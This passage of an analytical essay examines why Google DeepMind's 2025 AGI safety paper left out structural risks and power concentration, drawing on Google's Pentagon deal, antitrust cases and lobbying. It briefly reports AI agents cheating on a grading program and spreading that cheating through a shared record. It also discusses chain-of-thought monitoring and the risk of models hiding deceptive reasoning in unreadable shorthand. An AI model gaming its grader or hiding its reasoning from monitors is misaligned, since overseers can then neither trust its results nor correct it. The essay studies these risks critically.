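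It is less clear that this is a structural risk as the 2025 paper defines it. Correcting one agent would not have stopped the cheating in Vaid's groups, because a third of the agents cheated without any example to follow. But the paper's definition also excludes harms that one system's safety controls could have prevented, and whoever ran the group could have repaired the grading program or kept rejected work out of the shared record. The cheating also spread in minutes, far too fast to fit the description in Section 4.4. Inside one company, the paper's safeguards against misalignment should therefore apply, provided the company tests groups as well as individual agents. The problem becomes structural when the agents belong to dozens of companies and nobody controls the record they share.

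### The DeepMind Institute

On 16 September 2026, Google launched the DeepMind Institute as a public venue for this kind of work. The institute publishes essays on AGI and society by Google's researchers and outsiders. Its directors are Shane Legg; Demis Hassabis, now Google DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist; and James Manyika, Google's president of research, labs, technology and society. In their opening essay, they wrote that society needs broad debate to reach a consensus on the challenges of AI, as Curi (2026) reported in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*. They added that contributors "will not always agree".

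The opening essay still puts the familiar dangers of misuse and misalignment first. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that it lists cyberattacks and biological risks as present concerns and loss of control over self-improving systems as a future one. Structural questions come up mainly in the later essays.

A disclaimer on the DeepMind Institute's website describes its pieces as conversation starters that "should not be read as Google's official view". This lets an economist at Google recommend a tax that Google would dislike, and an outside philosopher write for the site without endorsing the company. But it also means that nobody can hold Google to anything in the essays. Three of the company's most senior people run the institute, so they could have announced a commitment there.

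*Economic policy for AGI*, by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, covers the economic side of gradual disempowerment. It evaluates eleven policies that societies could adopt to manage disruption from increasingly advanced AI. Mostly governments and voters would have to act, consistent with the 2025 paper's view that structural risks need public institutions. Such policies could replace lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues' warning about dependence on the state would still apply.

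*The case for global benefit from AI* is about how widely the gains from AI should spread. Curi lists global access among the institute's first themes, and Manyika told her he didn't see how anyone could handle AI safety "on a country-by-country basis". Wider access would reduce one kind of inequality, but it would not by itself give people control. A country whose hospitals all run on Gemini gets the benefits of AI but depends on a supplier abroad that can change the price or the model.

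*Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) comes closer to discussing power explicitly. It develops the argument that Bratton and Agüera y Arcas made in March. The essay suggests that AGI may arrive as societies of agents with greater abilities than any one model, and that people must learn to "orchestrate, govern, and live within" such networks. In this account, the intelligence of the whole will lie largely in the rules and procedures that connect the agents.

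If that is right, whoever writes those rules will have a great deal of influence. In *Agent networks*, Neely (2026) argues that a regulator can't inspect an arrangement of agents that keeps changing, but can ask who designed the layer that coordinates them, what that layer may do, and who answers for it. Bratton and his co-authors hold that performance doesn't depend directly on whether a human, a machine or a mixed group fills a role. Neely accepts this for the quality of the work, but wants a named person to be accountable for the whole system.

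Google is one of the companies writing such rules. In April 2025, the same month as the safety paper, it introduced Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different suppliers exchange messages and tasks. Two months later, it handed the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. This is a modest example of a developer giving up some control over a structure that others will depend on, and no law or treaty was needed. Google presumably also gains if more agents can work with its own.

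In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, the institute's only launch essay written wholly by an outsider, Stephen Cave (2026) argues that avoiding disaster is not enough and that people must decide which changes they want from AGI. Cave, who directs a research centre on AI at Cambridge, recommends doing so with humility, because some grand plans of the twentieth century turned out so badly. An essay site can help start a discussion of such goals, but it is awkward for a company to host a debate about its own power on a site it owns, with writers it chooses.

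### Hassabis's proposal for testing frontier models

The institute also republished *A framework for frontier AI and the dawning of a new age*, an essay Hassabis first posted on X. It is the most practical essay in the collection. Hassabis wants a flexible system for testing what frontier models can do, which would encourage responsible behaviour without holding back innovation. The tests would come from the industry body he proposed in July, modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokerage firms.

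The company's researchers had set aside structural risks partly because addressing them requires new institutions, but the proposal shows that the company's leaders are willing to help create one when they consider the problem important enough.

The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would initially lack FINRA's enforcement powers, government oversight and hold over its members. FINRA can fine brokers and ban them from the industry, and firms can't just leave if they dislike a decision. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

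Capability tests would mostly help with risks that the 2025 paper already covers, such as a model being able to explain how to make a pathogen. They can't show whether a civil service has lost the ability to work without the model. FINRA's approach might be more useful here. It collects records of bond trades from all its member firms, so it can see market patterns that no single firm can. An AI body could similarly ask every developer how much work its agents do in banking, medicine or government, and publish the totals. Kulveit and colleagues wanted such figures as early signs of disempowerment.

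### Shah and Dragan on competition and transparency

Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, made an argument about structure in *The case for reasoning transparency*, written for the institute's launch. Today's most capable models work through a problem in written steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can often read these steps and notice if a model is planning to deceive them. Shah and Dragan want developers to keep the steps readable.

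The essay criticises OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a worrying decline in the transparency of its reasoning, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Shah and Dragan argue that competition may weaken companies' incentive to keep reasoning transparent, and that regulation could help. They don't think progress has to stop, because developers can build more capable models if they design for transparency from the start.

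Competition would work here much as it did in the Uber case. Suppose a model costs less to run when it reasons in a private shorthand than in plain English. A company that insists on English then has higher costs, and customers who see only the final answers won't pay extra for readable reasoning. Each developer may give it up, although all of them would prefer that everyone kept it.

Shah and Dragan still want to prevent misalignment, but in the essay they look at it from the structural perspective of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 article. Their 2025 paper left competitive pressure to governance. In the essay they go further and say publicly that regulation has a part to play, although they are giving their own views and not Google's.

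Developers had already tried to protect transparency without a law. In July 2025, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and several other organisations published a joint paper. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and recommended that developers measure how well they can monitor it and consider the result when training and releasing models. Shah was one of the senior authors, and Dafoe, Dragan and Scott Emmons also took part. Some of these researchers were helping to create a norm with their competitors three months after co-writing Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety, which called norms hard for a developer to create.

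The complaint about Astra suggests that the norm did not hold for long, at least at OpenAI. That supports the doubts raised in the 2025 paper about what developers can achieve without public authority. But the complaint comes from Google employees and concerns a rival's newest product, so it needs to be checked against independent measurements. A legal requirement would settle the matter more fairly than an accusation because it would also apply to Gemini, and Google has the same incentive to save money on reasoning that its customers never read.

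## Google's interest in where the boundary lies

Google DeepMind's researchers can study terrorists and deceptive AI systems without embarrassing their employer, but to study power concentration thoroughly they would have to examine Google itself. They would need to consider who could overrule the company once it had AGI, what governments are allowed to do with Gemini, how Google's hold on other markets helps it spread its AI, and which laws it asks for. Google has something to lose on each of these questions, and much of its record is public.

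### Control of DeepMind

Before they sold the company, DeepMind's founders worried about who would control AGI. *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an article in The Economist's magazine 1843, recounts that Demis Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms of the sale, which brought $600 million in January 2014. According to 9to5Google's summary of the article, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. An ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built.

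The account of the contract comes from an unnamed person familiar with the deal. If it is accurate, the founders had negotiated a check against the abuse of AGI by a developer's own leaders or its parent company, a danger that the 2025 paper doesn't discuss. The strength of the check would have depended on who sat on the board.

DeepMind's managers later spent years seeking more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind non-profits use, according to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* The talks ended in April 2021, when DeepMind told its staff that Google had called them off, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Instead, a board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Such a board could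 stop a reckless researcher, but it would be poorly suited to protecting against Google itself.

Google had ordinary financial reasons to refuse to give up control of DeepMind. It had paid more than $500 million for the laboratory and was still funding it, though it made no profit. Still, the refusal shows how much Google valued control even when DeepMind earned it very little. The laboratory is worth far more to Google now, and Google's future depends heavily on what it produces. According to the Chinese profile of Iason Gabriel on 虎嗅网, the success of ChatGPT led Google to move its language-model researchers into DeepMind, which then had less freedom to do pure research.

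A safety team with power concentration in its scope would have to say who could stop Alphabet from using AGI as it pleased. Courts and regulators could, if they acted in time. Shareholders probably could not, because Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold roughly half the votes through a special class of shares. The team might well conclude that Google should restore something like the 2014 board, with outsiders on it, which would reopen a dispute the team's managers had already lost.

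### Weapons and the Pentagon

Hassabis has said that the 2014 sale agreement also ruled out any use of DeepMind's work by armed forces or intelligence agencies, according to Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Google adopted a narrower limit in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It let the contract lapse and published AI Principles that listed four "Applications we will not pursue", including weapons and surveillance, as Tiku and De Vynck (2025) reported in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*.

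Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In *Responsible AI*, Hassabis and James Manyika explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead in it. They wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together, including on national security. Google would still follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and would weigh each project's benefits against its risks. The new wording lets Google decide case by case on projects that the old wording ruled out.

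The same post announced a stricter Frontier Safety Framework, with new measures against theft and against AI systems that deliberately undermine human control. Google thus tightened these safeguards while loosening a limit on itself, two months before the 2025 paper appeared. The paper draws its boundary in much the same place. This could be a coincidence, since a safety framework and a policy on customers have different purposes, but Hassabis put his name to both changes.

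In April 2026, Google amended an existing contract to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which drew partly on a report by The Information, Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Nearly 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal. Fortune (2026) contrasted their failure with the 2018 protest, which had made Google wary of any defence work.

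Google's best defence is that a company shouldn't overrule an elected government about lawful uses of a product. A chief executive who could veto a country's defence policy would also hold a worrying amount of power. Shah and colleagues make a related point when they leave disputed questions about structural risks to political discussion. The customer's large say in what counts as lawful weakens this defence. Legislatures wrote most surveillance law before machines could read millions of messages, so a use can be legal because nobody foresaw it.

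The record is mixed. Tom's Hardware noted a Bloomberg report that Google withdrew in February, after an internal ethics review, from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Google still says that AI should not run weapons or surveillance without appropriate human oversight. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said he wanted to avoid depending on a single supplier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advised governments to do the same to make coups harder.

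Alex Turner, one of the 2025 paper's thirty authors, left Google DeepMind in June 2026 over the agreement. He had written a 25-page alternative with contract language and ways to oversee the military's use of Gemini, and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner writes that those staff never followed up with him and that the final deal contained no binding concession to employees with ethical concerns. This is Turner's account, and few outsiders can check the terms of a classified contract.

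A study of power concentration would have to assess agreements like this one. The earlier example of a government telling a company to switch off its safeguards was hypothetical, but Google has now agreed in advance to change some of its settings on request. Refusing could have been expensive. When Anthropic held to its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the government labelled it a supply-chain risk, which hurt its sales to other businesses.

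### Search, advertising and Gemini

Two federal judges have ruled that Google broke antitrust law to protect its dominance. In the search case, Google paid phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022 (Vaheesan, 2026, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*). Google handled about 90% of American queries for years, according to the Department of Justice. The advertising case concerned software that websites use to sell ad space. Google gave publishers full access to its advertising exchange, AdX, only if they used its ad server, DFP.

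| | Search | Advertising technology |
|---|---|---|
| Government sued | October 2020 | January 2023 |
| Judge ruled against Google | August 2024 | April 2025 |
| What the government wanted Google to sell | The Chrome browser, and perhaps the Android operating system later | AdX, and perhaps what remained of DFP later |
| What the judge ordered | No sale; limits on contracts, and some data for rivals | No sale; changes to how Google runs the business |
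| Bearing on AI products | The judgment covers Gemini | Slight, because the case is about publishers' tools |
| Late 2026 | Both sides are appealing | Google is appealing, and the government may |

Judge Amit Mehta's December 2025 final judgment in the search case lasts six years. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies In United States v. Google* (2025) explains how the judgment treats AI. Google accepted that the remedies should cover generative AI, but wanted looser rules for it because the original ruling hadn't been about AI. Mehta mostly sided with the government. For example, Google may not require a phone company to take the Gemini app in order to get another Google product. Agreements that make Google the default search engine must end after a year. Approved competitors, including AI companies, can obtain some of Google's web and user data, but not its algorithms or trained models.

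Competition from AI also helped Google in court. Chatbots had become a plausible substitute for many searches, and Mehta gave this competition as one reason for letting Google keep paying for default placement. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," he wrote, in a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press. Vaheesan, whose institute filed briefs for the government in both cases, thinks the two judges identified the wrongdoing but left Google with the means to repeat it.

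The appeals could still change this. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision on payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as reported in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google replies that it won customers by competing on the merits. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

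Google doesn't have a monopoly in AI, where OpenAI and Anthropic are at least its equals. But in the search case, the court found that Google had used its position in one market unlawfully, and the judge thought it might do so again with Gemini. A paper on structural risks that discussed how AI companies come to dominate would almost have to mention default placement and access to data, and Google was contesting remedies on both.

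Google DeepMind also released its paper at an awkward time, on 2 April 2025, about two weeks before the advertising ruling and shortly before the trial over search remedies. In March the government had dropped a demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic. If Google's own researchers had listed AI monopolies among the dangers of AGI, the government's lawyers could have quoted them in court, which gives the company a possible reason to prefer a list without market concentration. There is no public evidence that Google's lawyers asked for the omission, and a team that had never thought of monopoly as a severe harm would have written the same list.

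### What Google asks of governments

Shah and colleagues leave structural risks largely to norms and institutions, so it matters what Google, their employer, tells the people who create them. In March 2025, Google sent the White House comments on the planned AI Action Plan. It asked for national rules on frontier AI to replace a patchwork of state laws, and for freedom to train models on copyrighted material publicly available online. It warned that export controls could harm American companies and opposed disclosure rules that would reveal trade secrets.

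On liability, Google argued that a developer often can't see much of how other businesses use its model, and that those businesses are often better placed to manage the risks. Three weeks later, its researchers published their paper, which recommended that developers monitor use and vet customers who want access to dangerous capabilities. Both positions can be right, since Google can see the requests that reach its servers but not what a hospital does with the answers. Still, the company was asking for laws that require less of developers than its researchers recommended.

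Google had taken a similar position in California, where it opposed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill, which the governor vetoed, would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes or face a lawsuit from the state. In Europe, Google signed the Code of Practice in July 2025 but complained that the Code and the AI Act could slow the use of AI there.

Google's views on competition, like those of most large companies, depend on whether it leads the market in question. It told the court in the search case that the government's remedies would hold back American AI during a race with China. In September 2024, it had asked the European Commission to act against Microsoft, which has a larger cloud business, for allegedly using software licences to trap customers. It withdrew the complaint in November 2025, after the Commission had begun its own examination of the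 cloud market.

This lobbying counts against Google less than it might seem to, because much of it concerns misuse. SB 1047 was about weapons, cyberattacks and runaway systems, all of which the 2025 paper covers at length. The paper also includes a detailed list of good safeguards, which gives plaintiffs a standard to hold the company to. If the paper's scope simply followed Google's legal interests, the researchers would have had reason to say less about misuse too.

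Google's lobbying is a bigger problem for the paper's division of labour between engineers and legislators. Engineers can reasonably leave a problem to legislators, but Google is asking those legislators for fewer state laws and narrower disclosure. Its researchers called governance at least as important as technical work, and nobody at the company has to reconcile that statement with the lobbying.

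### What the leaders say about power

Hassabis has often said that companies shouldn't decide the future of AGI alone. In February 2025, he proposed an international research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, with an inspectorate like the one for atomic energy and a kind of technical United Nations to decide how to use the results. Such bodies would take a lot of power away from Google. He has also admitted, in the profile on 虎嗅网, that fierce commercial competition departs from his original plan, in which developers would have weighed each step more carefully.

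He has been less demanding about checks on his own company. Turner quotes him telling his biographer that he first wanted to ensure safety "in a way that would be trustless", meaning that it wouldn't depend on anyone's good faith. He later decided to focus on building trust with Google, so that he would have a say when safety questions came up. Turner asks what that influence has achieved, given the terms of the Pentagon agreement. It may have prevented something worse, but outsiders would have no way of knowing. It also works as a check only while he keeps his standing with Google and is willing to use it.

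Other people have worried about Hassabis's own power. In a 2017 email that a lawsuit later made public, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI told Elon Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They were Hassabis's rivals, and the email offers no evidence that he wanted one. They also told Musk that the structure he was proposing for OpenAI could give him absolute control of AGI. They seem to have been less worried about Hassabis himself than about the power his position could give him, and that worry applies to anyone who runs a leading laboratory.

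Besides calling for regulation, Shane Legg has discussed the economic side of disempowerment. In a Google DeepMind podcast in December 2025, he said that people now receive resources in return for their mental and physical labour, and that this system may not work once machines can do that labour. Kulveit and colleagues start their argument from the same point, but Legg treated it mainly as a question of how to distribute wealth.

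Allan Dafoe was the most explicit of the three, at least before he joined the company. In his 2018 research agenda, written at Oxford, he warned that AI could shift power away from the public towards elites and especially leaders. He also warned that the market for leading AI services might become a natural global oligopoly, in which only a few large firms can survive. Google would be an obvious candidate to be one of them. None of the three men appears to have publicly explained what would stop Google's own leaders from abusing AGI.

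### Research agendas from outside the companies

If researchers with no stake in Google draw the same boundary, Google's self-interest is a less likely explanation for it. The closest comparison in time is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May 2025. It came out of a conference that April, where more than a hundred participants from many countries tried to agree on what AI safety researchers should work on. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark were among its leading authors. Some participants worked for AI companies, including Google DeepMind, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

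The Singapore Consensus divides technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Like the Google DeepMind paper, it concentrates on technical problems and says little about which laws to pass. But it includes some structural work. Research on assessment includes forecasting the effects of AI on society. Research on control includes monitoring the wider collection of AI systems that many companies run, and studying how economic and security institutions could adapt.

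*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024), written mostly by academics, goes further. Its eighteen challenges include the safety of groups of AI systems, economic disruption and weak AI governance. It also covers alignment and misuse, so Anwar and colleagues evidently didn't think that including structural problems would make an agenda unmanageable.

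Other outsiders have chosen a narrower scope than Google DeepMind did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit with no AI product to sell, published a technical agenda in 2014 that dealt almost entirely with how to align a highly capable system. It left out misuse as well as structural risks. The institute believed that the mathematics was hard and neglected, which is reason enough for a small team to specialise.

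A team with no commercial interest might well leave structural risks out of a technical agenda, but it would be less likely to leave them out of a document that tries to cover the whole field. The Google DeepMind paper is somewhere between the two, because it is a technical agenda that begins by sorting all the risks of AGI into four areas.

The paper's definition of misuse compares less favourably, because Brundage and his co-authors, most of them from universities and non-profits, made no exception for the developer in their definition.

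### What an interest can prove

Google has an interest in keeping power concentration outside its safety team's remit. That doesn't make the paper's reasons bad, since the strength of an argument about norms and institutions doesn't depend on who makes it. The interest is a reason to check the argument more carefully. It can also be evidence of why someone accepted a weak argument, but only if people without the interest would not have accepted it.

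The exclusion of structural risks is stronger evidence of Google's influence if an independent team would have been unlikely to exclude them. Suppose a reader initially thinks it equally likely that Google's interests did or did not influence the boundary. Suppose also that a team under such influence would exclude structural risks 90% of the time. If an independent team would exclude them 60% of the time, learning of the exclusion raises the reader's estimate of influence from 50% to only 60%. If an independent team would exclude them 20% of the time, the estimate rises to 82%. These figures are invented, but judging by outside agendas, the first case seems nearer the truth for a technical paper, and the second for a survey of every risk.

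The history of structural risk also counts against a simple story of self-interest, since Google didn't invent the concept as a place to put inconvenient problems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were both at universities when they proposed the structural perspective. Their work still had some connection to the industry, because they thanked OpenAI as well as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for institutional support. However, we can infer little about the boundary from the concept's origin, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe didn't use it to leave anything out.

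The authors' public records make a cynical motive less plausible. Most of them are safety researchers, and several have since acted in ways inconvenient to their employer. Turner gave up his job, and Shah and Dragan have publicly argued for regulation that would also bind Gemini. People who wanted to protect Google from scrutiny would probably not have done this. But the thirty authors may not all have had the same view, and it is possible that none of them thought about Google's ownership or contracts.

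A boundary can serve a company even if nobody intended it to. Google decides which researchers to hire and which teams to fund, and engineers naturally choose problems they can solve. Google also controls what its researchers publish. On 1 April 2025, the day before the paper came out, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of research, in some cases delaying papers for six months, and that staff found it harder to publish results that made Gemini look bad. Nothing suggests that this vetting changed the safety paper, but researchers who know that a topic will cause trouble may drop it before anyone objects.

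The effect of this boundary is easier to establish than the motive for it. The paper sets out months of work for Google's engineers but covers almost nothing that concerns Alphabet's board, such as who may approve a military contract or what would happen to AGI if the leadership changed. Google's rivals and regulators have to raise those questions from outside, with less information.

Google could provide better evidence of its good faith than any statement by its leaders. For example, it could ask an independent group to study Google's power over AI, give the group access to the relevant contracts, and promise in advance to publish the findings with only narrow redactions. The DeepMind Institute would be an obvious place to publish them.
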